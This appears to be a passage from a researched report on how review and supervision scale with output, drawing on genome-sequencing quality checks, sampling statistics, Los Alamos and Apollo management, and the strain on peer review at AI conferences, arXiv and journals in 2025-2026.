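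Schmutz, Wheeler and colleagues then published a much larger assessment, *Quality assessment of the human genome sequence*, in 2004. One Stanford centre did most of the checking. The team examined 197 clones from seven centres, spread over the months in which the centres had submitted them. For each clone, they prepared and sequenced new fragments to an average depth of three to four readings per base, combined the new data with the old and finished the clone again. They then compared their version with the submitted one. They counted an error only if the centre's own data supported the correct reading, to avoid blaming the centre for changes that arose while the DNA was being copied.

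| Measure | Three largest US-funded centres in the study | Four smaller centres | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones examined | 117 | 80 | 197 |
| Bases examined | 20.3 million | 13.9 million | 34.2 million |
| Wrong bases, excluding significant errors | 1 in 79,621 | 1 in 36,448 | 1 in 53,758 |
| Significant errors | 5 | 8 | 13 |

All seven centres comfortably met the standard for single bases. A significant error was a single mistake, such as a missing stretch or a wrong join, that made at least 50 neighbouring bases wrong. The 13 significant errors made up under 3% of the separate mistakes but affected 12 of the 197 clones (6.1%). With a sample of that size, the true share of affected clones could plausibly be from about 3% to 10%. For most of these errors, the centre's own data showed signs of trouble, so more careful finishing might have caught them.

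Schmutz and colleagues expected about one significant error per 6 million bases, after weighting the centres by how much of the genome they had sequenced. At that rate, the 2.85 billion bases reported in *Finishing the euchromatic sequence of the human genome* (2004) would contain about 475 such errors. This is a rough estimate, and the sample located only 13 of them. Schmutz and colleagues warned against extending their rates to the whole genome, because the centres kept changing their methods and the sample missed the earliest and latest work.

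Two other large contributors, which together produced about 39% of the genome, exchanged 38 clones and reassembled each other's data without new sequencing. They found only one wrong base in 651,000. Some of the difference may come from better work, but this check can't detect every error that new sequencing reveals, so the rates aren't comparable.

Coverage fell as the project grew. The 1997 exercise examined 9% of the available clones. The Stanford team examined 20 times as many bases, but these made up only 1.2% of the finished genome. Such low coverage was acceptable because the centres' own finishers had already worked through the clones, so the outside reviewers only had to measure the quality of that work.

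### What a clean sample can rule out

An outside check of this kind estimates the average defect rate. Suppose a reviewer examines 300 randomly chosen items and finds no defects. If 1% of all items were defective, the chance of such a clean sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The clean sample therefore supports a defect rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For clean samples of other sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items examined.

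The result is much weaker protection against rare disasters. If 10 of 100,000 outputs contain a disastrous flaw, each flaw has a 0.3% chance of being in a sample of 300. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 3%.

| Flawed items in 100,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | about 300 |
| 100 | 26% | about 3,000 |
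| 10 | 3% | about 26,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

In the hypothetical organization described earlier, a review takes 8 hours and a reviewer gives 200 hours a year. With one review per output, 12 people could check 300 outputs in a year, but checking 26,000 would take 1,040 people. Those 1,040 people would have a good chance of finding at least one of the ten flaws, but a 95% chance of finding all ten would require about 99,500 reviews, which would cover nearly every output.

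### Which assumptions hold for research

These calculations assume that reviewers choose items at random. A research organization can do this if it keeps a complete list of its outputs and the producers have no say in which ones reviewers see. Published papers wouldn't provide a random sample of research outputs, because authors and editors have already selected them. Random selection also doesn't make different kinds of work comparable. If 300 reviews cover 30 subjects, each subject gets about ten, and ten reviews that find no defects support only the conclusion that the defect rate in that subject is below about 26%.

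A past sample can guide future work only while the process stays stable. Researchers change their methods even more often than the sequencing centres did, and a new instrument, team or version of an AI system can make earlier samples irrelevant. Continued sampling will quickly reveal a large rise in defects, since Dodge and Romig's plan stops 90% of lots once defects reach 3%. The organization then needs enough reviewers in reserve to examine the failed work in full.

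Dodge and Romig also assume that inspectors catch every defect in the pieces they examine. This is reasonable for a shell that either fits a gauge or doesn't. Genome checkers came close to catching every error only by redoing much of the laboratory work. Scientific referees miss far more, as the low overlap between two referees' criticisms shows. If reviewers recognize 60% of serious errors, finding none in a sample of 300 supports an error rate below about 1.7% instead of 1%. If they all overlook the same kind of error, a larger sample won't reveal it. An organization may therefore do better to review fewer items in greater depth.

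Research differs most from factory work in how much a single failure can matter. Dodge and Romig warned that sampling may be unsuitable for characteristics vital to a product where full inspection is possible. One wrong base in 50,000 does little harm to most uses of a genome, but one wrong finding about a drug's safety can injure many people, even if the other 99,999 findings are correct. Sampling suits the parts of research where single errors do little harm and are easy to recognize, such as data entry, unit conversions and references. An organization can combine it with full review of anything that could do serious harm, if someone can identify those items beforehand. A study's subject is often enough to identify them, as with a drug trial, but a result that looks minor at first may later become the basis for many others.

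## Supervisors at Los Alamos and in the Apollo programme

Supervisors spend much of their time on problems that producers can't solve themselves, whereas full checking and sampling both start from finished work. If producers handle nearly everything on their own, one supervisor can look after many of them. The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos and the Apollo Moon programme both relied on this independence as they grew.

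### Which problems reach a supervisor

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why organizations divide problems in this way. In its model, some problems come up often and others rarely. Learning to solve a kind of problem takes effort, so it is worthwhile only for someone who will meet that problem often enough. Production workers therefore learn to handle the common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialized problem solvers. These solvers receive problems from many workers, so they see rare ones often enough to justify learning to solve them.

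Workers wouldn't need a hierarchy if they always knew whom to ask. Garicano assumes that it is hard to match a problem with someone who can solve it, so a worker who is stuck asks the next level up. If nobody there knows the answer, the problem goes up another level, and only the most exceptional problems reach the top. Each question takes some of a solver's time, even if the solver can't answer it, which limits how many workers one solver can help.

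That number rises when questions take less time to answer, and workers can then learn less and ask more. It also rises when learning becomes easier, because workers solve more problems themselves and need the solver less.

The model assumes that workers know when they need help. A researcher who believes a wrong answer is right won't ask for it.

### How many producers one supervisor can serve

Suppose each producer meets q problems a week and passes a share e of them to a supervisor, who spends h hours on each. (In the earlier formula, q counted finished items per year.) If the supervisor has H hours a week, the span of control is

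span = H / (qeh).

One supervisor working 40 hours a week can serve 10 producers if each producer has 10 problems a week and passes a tenth of them up to the supervisor, who spends 4 hours on each. The table shows what happens when producers work faster.

| Problems per producer per week | Share passed up | Supervisor hours per producer | Producers per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 10 |
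| 100 | 0.1 | 40 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 400 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 40 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 4 | 10 |

If producers handle a hundred times as many problems and still need help with a tenth of them, each producer needs ten full-time supervisors. To keep one supervisor for every ten producers, the producers must solve 99.9% of their problems themselves, up from 90%.

Such a fall is plausible when most of the extra problems are repeats, because a supervisor's answer to one case can settle all the later ones, much as one set of Blanch's worksheets served for thousands of table entries. The fall is much harder to achieve when producers use their extra speed to try new things, since more of the problems will be ones nobody has solved before.

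A span of 10 also leaves the supervisor no spare time. By the queueing formula used earlier, if a supervisor had 8 producers, each would wait 16 working hours for help. With 9 producers, the wait would be 36 hours, almost a full working week.

Adding layers of management takes few extra people. At the original rate, 1,000 producers need 100 supervisors. If these supervisors also pass up a tenth of the problems they receive, and each of those problems takes a more senior person 4 hours, they need 10 senior supervisors, who need one director. That makes 111 people above the producers, or 0.111 per producer. The director sees 10 of the 10,000 problems that arise each week.

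These figures hold only if supervisors ignore the problems that producers have solved. Suppose a supervisor also spends six minutes looking over each problem. At 10 problems a week, this adds an hour per producer and cuts the span from 10 to 8. At 1,000 problems a week, it adds 100 hours per producer, so each producer needs 2.6 supervisors even if only one problem in 1,000 is passed up to a supervisor.

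Without that quick look, mistakes that producers don't notice get through. If producers are unknowingly wrong on 1% of their problems, a group of ten lets through one such mistake a week at the original rate and 100 at the higher rate. Producers who pass a low share of problems up to the supervisor may therefore be very capable or overconfident, and the supervisor's workload would be the same either way.

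### Growth at Los Alamos

Los Alamos was the New Mexico laboratory where the United States designed and built the first atomic bombs. The theoretical physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed it from its opening in spring 1943. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) reports that the initial plan provided for about 100 scientists and a somewhat larger total staff. The working population then doubled about every nine months on average. At that pace, it would have grown eightfold in the 27 months from April 1943 to July 1945.

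The laboratory began with four technical divisions, for theory, experimental physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and ordnance. Each division consisted of several groups. Group leaders answered to division leaders, who answered to Oppenheimer. A reorganization in August 1944 raised the number of technical divisions to seven. In March 1945, two projects gained division status, one to test a bomb in the desert and one to prepare for combat use. Another division, for engineering and production, followed in July.

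| Date | Estimated staff (April 1943 = 1) | Technical divisions | Estimated staff per division (April 1943 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1943 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| August 1944 | 3.4 | 7 | 2.0 |
| July 1945 | 8 | 10 | 3.2 |

The staff figures are estimates calculated from the average growth rate, not headcounts. They still make it unlikely that the number of division leaders kept up with the staff, since there were roughly three times as many people per division at the end. The number of administrative units also grew more slowly, from 8 in July 1944 to 11 a year later, while the average growth rate implies that total staff rose about 2.5 times.

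Group leaders may have handled much of the extra supervision as staff numbers grew. They gave most of the day-to-day help, so the number of scientists per group leader would be a better measure of supervision than the number of people per division. The ratio of leaders to staff could have held steady within groups even if it fell at higher levels.

The mix of staff also changed. Hawkins and colleagues report that scientific staff made up a declining proportion of recruits, although their number rose almost every month until the end of the war. The laboratory needed only a few more senior scientists but many junior ones, and security rules prevented it from recruiting at universities in the usual way. Many recruits came through the Special Engineer Detachment, an army unit for technically trained soldiers. In May 1945, 29% of its members at Los Alamos had college degrees.

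Around August 1944, the laboratory's work shifted from research to development and engineering. Once chemists had settled on a way of purifying plutonium, for example, others could repeat it with less expert advice. The laboratory may therefore have needed fewer senior scientists per head in 1945 than in 1943, even though less experienced staff would normally need more help.

Headcounts overstate how much time these leaders had for supervision. Los Alamos left most administration to working scientists instead of hiring a large administrative staff. Hawkins and colleagues think this made the laboratory more united but less efficient. In the span formula, a group leader who spends half the week on research has an H of 20 hours instead of 40, and so can supervise half as many people.

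### When too many problems reached the top

Oppenheimer ran the laboratory with a Governing Board of division leaders, senior administrators and people responsible for technical liaison. The board began with seven members, including Oppenheimer, and later had ten. It was supposed to connect the work of the divisions, for instance by using the latest nuclear measurements to set requirements for the bomb's designers. In the first eight months, however, it spent about two-thirds of its time on matters such as housing, transport and pay. It once decided who would get a single pickup truck, and in May 1943 it assigned the last six apartments.

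Most of these problems were easy, but they went to the top because the new laboratory had few people lower down with the authority or experience to settle them. Division leaders spent time on apartments that they could have spent on physics. The share of problems passed up depends on how much authority and experience people lower down have, as well as on how difficult the work is.

A problem can also go to someone who has authority but doesn't know enough to solve it. In June 1943, the laboratory's personnel director proposed a salary scale with rules for increases. The Manhattan District, the army organization in charge of the bomb project, and the University of California, which ran the laboratory under contract, did not approve it until February 1944, and until then nobody could be promoted under a regular system. Hawkins and colleagues trace much of the trouble to the army's contracting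 officer, who could veto salary decisions but worked in Los Angeles and knew little about conditions at the laboratory. They suggest that moving him to Los Alamos or giving the laboratory a stronger personnel office would have helped.

By mid-1944, the Governing Board was seriously overburdened. Oppenheimer replaced it with an Administrative Board of nine and a Technical Board of sixteen. Five people sat on both, so the two boards had 20 different members, twice as many as the old board at its largest.

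In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from the production reactors split spontaneously too often for a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of nuclear material into another. The laboratory had been organized around making such guns. It had to switch to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a sphere of plutonium from all sides, and it created two new divisions for the purpose. The average time per problem is a poor guide here, because one finding gave the senior staff months of extra work.

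The Technical Board couldn't handle everything that followed, and it eventually stopped meeting. Smaller committees took over narrower jobs, such as buying detonators or planning experiments with uranium metal. Another, the Cowpuncher Committee, pushed the implosion work forward and published a progress report twice a month. Members of a specialized committee needed less time to understand each problem because they already knew the background.

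The committees drew repeatedly on the same few people, so counting committee seats would greatly overstate the number of supervisors. Robert Bacher, who led one of the two new divisions, sat on both of the 1944 boards and on at least three of the later committees. William Parsons, a navy captain, led the ordnance division and the combat project, chaired a scheduling committee and was an associate director.

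Oppenheimer also reduced the need for supervision by letting scientists share information. Military practice was to tell people only what they needed for their own work, but Los Alamos held a weekly Colloquium open to all staff members, meaning people with scientific degrees or equivalent training. Anyone who attended regularly could learn about most of the laboratory's problems and progress. Group leaders also met in a Coordinating Council, and after August 1944 theorists were assigned to experimental groups and attended their meetings.

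In Garicano's model, problems go up a hierarchy because it is hard to find the person who can solve them. The Colloquium and the visiting theorists made that person easier to find, so a scientist could more often take a problem straight to a colleague. This increased the risk to secrecy, which the army accepted partly because the whole laboratory was isolated and fenced.

### Outside experts at Los Alamos

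In spring 1943, General Leslie Groves, who was in charge of the bomb project, appointed five outsiders to review the laboratory's plans. W. K. Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chaired the committee. Its members took part in the planning conferences that April and reported on 10 May. They asked whether the laboratory was working on the right things in the right order, and did not check individual results, which hardly existed yet.

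The committee approved the nuclear physics programme but recommended two changes that would require more staff. One was for Los Alamos to purify plutonium itself, which would take about 30 more chemists and technicians. The other, which Oppenheimer had already urged in March, was to start engineering the weapon immediately instead of waiting until the nuclear research was almost complete. The committee estimated that the engineering work would double the laboratory's staff.

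One committee member, E. L. Rose, was an expert on gun design. An ordinary gun of the required power seemed much too large and heavy for an aircraft to carry, but Rose pointed out that this gun did not have to be durable, so it could be far lighter. The committee had one member for every 20 scientists in the original plan, but its members spent weeks on the task rather than years, so counted as full-time equivalents they would add very little to a review ratio.

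The committee also advised Oppenheimer to appoint a director of ordnance and engineering, an associate director and an administrative officer. Hawkins and colleagues report that the laboratory couldn't fill the last two posts at the time. An assistant took over non-technical administration in January 1944, and two associate directors took office in the reorganization later that year. The laboratory therefore got these supervisors between 8 and about 15 months after it recognized the need for them, and the number of people to supervise kept growing in the meantime.

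When the Danish physicist Niels Bohr arrived at Los Alamos as a consultant in December 1943, many small, pressing problems had drawn physicists away from studying fission itself, and this had made some important predictions unreliable. Bohr noticed the gap, which nobody inside the laboratory was trying to fill, and his interest led to new theoretical work and experiments that answered many of the open questions. Producers take problems to their supervisors when they can't continue without a solution, but they could continue without solving this one.

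Other consultants had knowledge that was scarce at every level of the laboratory. Most of the physicists were nuclear specialists with little experience of fluid flow, so promoting more of them to supervisor would not have supplied that knowledge. Fluid flow matters in an implosion because metal under enough pressure moves like a liquid. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert, explained that the boundary between two materials becomes unstable when the lighter one pushes the heavier, and this principle influenced the design of the implosion bomb.

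### NASA's staff and its contractors

Apollo was the American programme that first landed people on the Moon, in 1969. The space agency NASA ran it but bought most of the design and manufacturing from companies. NASA's engineers therefore supervised people who worked for other organizations, often through several layers of contractors and subcontractors.

The workforce figures below come from *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a history of how NASA obtained the money and people for the programme.

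| | 1960 | Mid-1960s | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA civil servants | 10,000 | 36,000 (1966) | 3.6 times |
| Contractor employees | 36,500 | 376,700 (1965) | 10.3 times |
| Civil servants per contractor employee | 0.27 | 0.10 | |

The ratio of NASA staff to contractor staff fell by about 65% between 1960 and the mid-1960s. To keep the 1960 ratio, NASA would have needed about 103,000 civil servants. The two mid-1960s figures are a year apart, but this can't explain a fall of that size.

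The counts are only a rough guide to supervision. Kennedy had not yet set the goal of a Moon landing in 1960, so most of that year's 36,500 contractor employees must have been working on other NASA projects. Many civil servants did research, ran test facilities or kept accounts, and had no contractors to oversee. The contractor total also includes the companies' own managers and inspectors. If only a tenth of contractor employees supervised or inspected others' work, they would have outnumbered NASA's entire staff.

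The ratio of all reviewers to all producers may therefore have fallen by much less than 65%, or not at all. It is clearer that companies took on more of the review of their own work. The US Army had done something similar during the war by making suppliers bear the cost of bad lots. But a company inspector answers to managers who also want to meet a delivery date.

### How NASA oversaw the companies

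NASA's laboratories, the universities and the contractors all had their own ways of working. To bring them together, NASA's first administrator, T. Keith Glennan, borrowed a system called program management from the military and its suppliers. A central office tracks cost, schedule and technical progress against an agreed plan, so that senior managers can concentrate on departures from it. NASA extended the system for Apollo, and *The Program Management Concept* names General Samuel Phillips as the central figure. He had run the development of the Minuteman nuclear missile for the US Air Force.

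Formal design reviews let NASA's engineers look for problems that contractors had not reported. At a preliminary design review, they examined the general approach before the contractor worked out the details. A critical design review followed when the detailed drawings were nearly complete, before full production. Inspectors later compared the finished hardware with its drawings, and NASA held further reviews to decide whether to accept a spacecraft and whether it was ready to fly. The number of reviews depended on the number of designs and vehicles, not on how often a contractor asked for help.

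NASA also kept resident staff at the main contractors' plants, where they could see the work daily. Military inspectors already stationed at many aerospace plants did much of the routine inspection for NASA. The Defense Department paid them, so NASA's headcount does not include them.

Support contractors also supplied reviewers. *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the programme's spacecraft, describes a contract with General Electric that called for almost a thousand people. More than half worked near the launch site in Florida, designing and assembling equipment to test the spacecraft before flight. The rest went to three NASA centres and to contractors' plants, where they helped ensure hardware quality and carried out special studies. Even if all of them had been reviewers, they would have added less than 3% to NASA's staff.

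These helpers needed supervision too. NASA's Apollo manager in Houston warned General Electric, in capital letters, to do nothing without a work order approved by his office. NASA headquarters wanted General Electric's specialists to oversee the programme, but every study they did in Houston first took some of the local managers' time.

Overseers also need enough technical skill to know when a contractor is wrong. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, responsible for the Saturn rockets, kept some design and development work in-house. Its director, Wernher von Braun, called this the "dirty hands" philosophy. According to *Managing Saturn*, his team had handled one main project at a time for the army, but had many after it moved to NASA. Hands-on work took time away from supervising these projects, but it helped the engineers judge a contractor's work quickly.

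### The Phillips review and the Apollo fire

North American Aviation built both the Apollo command module, which carried the astronauts, and the second stage of the Saturn V rocket. By late 1965, both were behind schedule and over budget. Phillips took a team to the company that November and December to find out why, and wrote to its president that he was not satisfied with either project. Among other things, his team found that NASA's inspectors were catching many manufacturing defects that the company's own inspectors had missed.

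That finding supports the case for outside inspectors, since the company's own checks were not enough. It does not show that the projects had too few people, because Phillips thought the company's space division was overstaffed and would do better work with fewer. The main faults he described were in planning, control of costs and changes, and workmanship.

On 27 January 1967, a fire in a command module killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal. The Apollo 204 Review Board, which NASA appointed to investigate, couldn't identify the source of ignition with certainty but thought an electrical arc was the most likely. It found that the cabin contained pure oxygen under pressure, a lot of flammable material and vulnerable wiring. The crew also had no way to get out quickly, because the inner hatch opened inwards and the pressure held it shut.

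Some of the Board's findings point to weak oversight. North American delivered the spacecraft in August 1966 with 113 significant engineering orders not yet carried out, and nobody knew the full number of unfinished items. The Board found faults in design, workmanship and quality control. It also criticized how NASA's centres worked with each other and with the contractor, which had made the programme slow to respond to changes. More inspectors might have caught some of the bad wiring, and with better records NASA would have known what it was accepting.

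Other causes of the fire had little to do with the number of overseers. NASA had chosen pure oxygen, although North American had at first suggested an oxygen-nitrogen mixture. Pure oxygen made the equipment lighter and simpler, and the earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had used it without a fatal fire. The rehearsal's planners did not classify it as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel. More reviewers with the same assumptions would probably have approved the test too. Pressure to land on the Moon before 1970 also made it harder to stop and reconsider.

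At least one warning did reach a senior supervisor. At a review shortly before delivery, the astronauts told Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft programme in Houston, that they were concerned about the amount of flammable material in the cabin. Shea told his staff to have North American remove it, but he did not follow up himself, and a lot of it was still there in January. In the span formula, a problem is finished once the supervisor has spent h hours on it. Shea's decision took little time, but making sure that people carried it out would have taken more.

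No comparable programme had more overseers, so it is impossible to say how much of the blame belongs to the falling ratio of NASA staff to contractors. After the fire, NASA replaced much of the flammable material and had the company design a hatch that opened outwards quickly. It also changed the cabin atmosphere on the launch pad to a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen, and hired Boeing to help coordinate its centres and contractors.

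## Editors and referees in journals and conferences

Journals and conferences draw most of their reviewers from the people who write papers, unlike Apollo, where most of the engineers worked for different employers from the civil servants who oversaw the program. A new researcher writes papers that need review and, after some training, can review other people's. Peer review could therefore grow along with science for decades without anyone planning how many referees it needed.

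### From editors to outside referees

Early journals rarely used referees. Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society in London, founded *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665 and chose most of its contents himself. The Society made a committee responsible for choosing papers in 1752 and began collecting written referees' reports in the 1830s, but many other journals continued to rely on their editors. In 1936, Albert Einstein withdrew a paper from the *Physical Review* because its editor had shown it to an outside expert. *Nature* published the structure of DNA in 1953 without consulting referees, and made outside refereeing routine only in 1973.

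An editor who decides alone can read only so many papers and can't be an expert on all of them. Unpaid referees add reading time and expertise. But the editor still has to find them, weigh their advice and make the decision, so editors' work also grows with submissions.

### The balance condition

If each submission gets k reviews, a team that submits s papers a year uses s × k reviews a year. When all referees are also authors, the system stays in balance only if the average team writes as many reviews as it uses. If each paper gets three reviews, a team of four that submits two papers a year uses six, so each member would have to write one and a half, while someone who submits two papers alone would have to write all six.

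The number of reviews authors owe depends on how many papers they submit, including those that aren't accepted. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences, reports 76,139 reviews and 5,355 accepted papers for its 2026 round, or about 14 reviews per accepted paper. A typical submission got about four reviews. Authors who wrote four reviews for each paper they published would supply less than a third of the reviews the conference used.

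For a whole field, let S be the number of submissions a year and A the number of different authors. If a share f of the authors can and will referee, and each of these writes r reviews a year, supply equals demand when

f × A × r = S × k,

so each referee has to write

r = k × (S/A) / f.

Suppose each author makes 0.4 submissions a year, each submission gets three reviews, and 80% of authors referee. Each referee then writes 1.5 reviews a year. Like the review ratio, this figure stays the same if the number of authors doubles, but rises to 3 if each author submits twice as much. It also rises to 3 if the share of authors who referee halves, and to 6 if both changes happen.

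Fast growth lowers f even without AI, because new authors can't referee well straight away. Suppose it takes three years to become a competent referee and few people leave the field. If the number of authors grows by 5% a year, about 86% of them have been in the field for three years. If it grows by 50% a year, only about 30% have, and each has to write nearly three times as many reviews. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, by the conference's program chairs, likewise argues that a stable field should settle at a point where every paper has enough qualified reviewers, but a field with far more newcomers than experts may not.

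### Consistency as NeurIPS grew

If growth had used up the supply of good referees, their decisions should have become more arbitrary. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran the same test in 2014 and 2021, and its submissions rose from 1,678 to 9,122 between those years. Each time, the organizers picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two committees judge each one independently.

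Cortes and Lawrence (2021) analysed the 2014 experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Of 166 papers with two verdicts, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%, so each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. If both had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 64, so the referees did better than chance but were far from full agreement.

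Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers in 2021. They estimated that, again, about half the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process. Their analysis also suggests that accepting a smaller share of papers would make the choice more arbitrary.

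By this measure, peer review got no worse while submissions grew more than fivefold. That is good evidence that a field can recruit referees from a growing population of authors. It is weaker evidence about the present, because both experiments took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Referees can also agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence found that, among the papers accepted in 2014, referees' scores were unrelated to how often other researchers later cited them.

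### Faster review in the COVID-19 pandemic

In early 2020, medical journals promised to publish research on the new coronavirus quickly. *Pandemic publishing* (Horbach, 2020) compared 669 articles that 14 medical journals published before and during the pandemic. For articles on the coronavirus, the time from submission to publication fell by 49% on average, mostly because peer review took less time. The journals did not publish articles on other subjects any faster.

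A referee who needs eight hours for a review may still take weeks to send it, because other work comes first. A journal can shorten this wait for urgent papers by moving them to the front of the queue, as long as they are a minority. If every submission had priority, each would wait about as long as before, unless referees spent more hours reviewing or took less time over each paper.

Referees also seem to have asked for less. For *No time for that now!* (2021), Horbach read the published review reports of the *British Medical Journal* and *eLife*, and found that referees of COVID-19 papers requested fewer additional experiments and wrote more cooperative comments than referees of other papers. Asking for less can be sensible in an emergency, because an extra experiment takes months and doctors needed some guidance at once, but it still reduces the depth of review.

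*Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung, Di Santo and colleagues, 2021) compared 686 COVID-19 articles with articles from before the pandemic. The COVID-19 articles were accepted in a median of 13 days, against 110 for the earlier ones, and scored lower on methodological quality for every type of study. Hurried review may explain only part of the difference in quality, because doctors had also designed and run the studies in a hurry.

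In May 2020, *The Lancet* published the best-known failure, a study of the drug hydroxychloroquine that claimed to use the records of some 96,000 patients. Outside researchers soon pointed out implausible numbers, and three of its authors retracted the paper in June because they couldn't get the data for an independent audit. The paper would probably have passed a slower review too, because referees seldom see the raw data.

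### The large AI conferences

Since 2024, submissions to AI conferences have grown faster than almost anywhere else in science. The table lists the conferences in order of paper deadline. A dash marks a missing count.

| Conference | Papers due | Submissions | Reviewers | Reviewers per submission | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | October 2024 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 1.58 | – |
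| NeurIPS 2025 | May 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 0.95 | – |
| AAAI-26 | August 2025 | nearly 29,000 | 28,000 (whole committee) | 0.97 | at least 46,000 |
| ICLR 2026 | September 2025 | 19,525 | 21,674 | 1.11 | 76,139 |
| ICML 2026 | January 2026 | over 24,000 | over 17,000 | 0.71 | – |
| ICLR 2027 | September 2026 | about 56,000 (unofficial) | – | – | – |

The *ICLR2026 Fact Sheet* by ICLR (2026) gives the ICLR counts of submissions and reviewers for 2025 and 2026. NeurIPS's program chairs published the NeurIPS figures in their reflections on the 2025 review process. The rows can't be added together, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. ICLR 2026 rejected 8,408 papers after review, and authors withdrew another 5,042.

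Between the 2025 and 2026 rounds, ICLR's submissions rose by 68% but its reviewers by only 18%. With four reviews per paper in both years, the average load would have risen from 2.5 reviews per reviewer to 3.6. The actual load in 2026 was higher, about 4.2, because only 18,054 people provided reviews. However, ICLR had more area chairs, who do the work of editors by overseeing the reviews and recommending decisions. Their number roughly doubled, from 823 to 1,634, so submissions per area chair fell from 14 to 12.

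Submissions to AAAI, a general AI conference, about doubled in a year while its program committee tripled, so committee members per submission rose by about half, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). The papers had 75,000 different authors, or 0.37 committee members per author. AAAI removed papers that broke its rules and gave each of the remaining 22,977 at least two human reviews and one AI review. A conference can evidently recruit thousands of extra people within a year, but the headcount doesn't show how many of them were experts in the papers they judged.

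*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026), which reports an experiment on referees' use of AI, gives over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers for ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning. A critical blog post, *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, gives "over 33000" submissions. The lower count is more reliable, because Dudík was one of that year's program chairs, while the post cites no source and is inconsistent about related numbers. It first says the organizers flagged 800 reviews and rejected 500 papers, then says they rejected 800 papers. The higher count may include abstracts whose authors never sent a full paper, but the post doesn't confirm this.

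The counts for ICLR 2027 show a similar gap. 侯 (2026) reports in the China Science Daily article *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* that submission numbers on the conference's website passed 60,000 after the abstract deadline. These are serial numbers and can include abstracts that never became papers. A table by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, which Hiemstra (2026) reposted on 8 October, gives 55,972, with a note that this is more than all earlier ICLR conferences combined. ICLR's blog still listed no official total in late November. About 56,000 is therefore the more cautious estimate, and fewer papers will reach referees, because the organizers will first remove those that break the rules.

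56,000 submissions would be almost three times the 2026 total. At four reviews each, they would need about 224,000 reviews. The 18,054 people who reviewed in 2026 would have to write about 12 each, or the conference would need some 53,000 reviewers writing as many reviews each as the 2026 average.

The first reviews appeared in early November, and authors soon complained about them online. 机器之心's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026) collects several cases, including a referee who admitted not having the background to assess a paper. The paper's author appreciated the honesty and blamed the people who assign papers. A handful of complaints can't show how common such mismatches are, but mismatches are to be expected when a conference needs many more referees at short notice.

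### arXiv and the journals

arXiv's 40,363 submissions in September 2026 were a record, up from 20,569 two years earlier and 9,869 in September 2016, according to The Insider (2026). Submissions thus grew by about 10% a year between 2016 and 2024, and by about 40% a year after that. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts the number of volunteer moderators at 150 to 300. If each paper took one moderator five minutes, September's papers would have cost each volunteer between 11 and 22 hours. The delays reached good papers too, some of which waited days or weeks, IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026) reports.

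Journals saw a smaller rise that also sped up in 2026. Hansen (2026) reports in *The Pressure Point* that submissions through ScholarOne, a system many journals use to handle manuscripts, reached 3.86 million in 2025, 7% more than the year before. In the first quarter of 2026, they were 33% higher than a year earlier. The company that sells ScholarOne published these figures, and they may partly reflect changes in which journals use it.

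The editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, studied five years of submissions, starting about two years before the release of ChatGPT, and found that submissions rose 42% after the release. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* gives the totals for the whole period as 6,957 submissions by 11,887 authors, with 10,389 reviews by 2,519 reviewers. There were therefore 0.21 reviewers per author and 1.5 reviews per submission. The number of reviews per submission is low because many papers never reach referees. If each refereed paper received three reviews, about half of the submissions were rejected before review. WashU confirms that the journal rejects most recent submissions, many of them at an initial screening by deputy editors, but gives no rates.

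### More authors or more AI

Submissions grow when there are more authors and when each author submits more. In Nee and colleagues' figures for mathematics on arXiv, extra authors account for slightly more than half the growth. This split does not measure AI's share of the growth, because AI also adds authors by letting people write a plausible paper in a field they hardly know, and established researchers may submit more because jobs have become harder to get.

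ICLR's program chairs note that much of the growth in machine learning came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the research. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, had 16,092 submissions in 2026, up 24%. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports that submissions had more than doubled in five years. That takes growth of about 15% a year, so CVPR was already expanding fast for ordinary reasons, such as more students and money entering AI.

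The sudden acceleration on arXiv and at the journals is harder to explain that way. Training a researcher takes years, so the number of researchers can't have jumped enough within months to raise growth from 7% to 33%. AI tools are the most likely cause of most of that change, although no study has compared similar fields with and without access to them.

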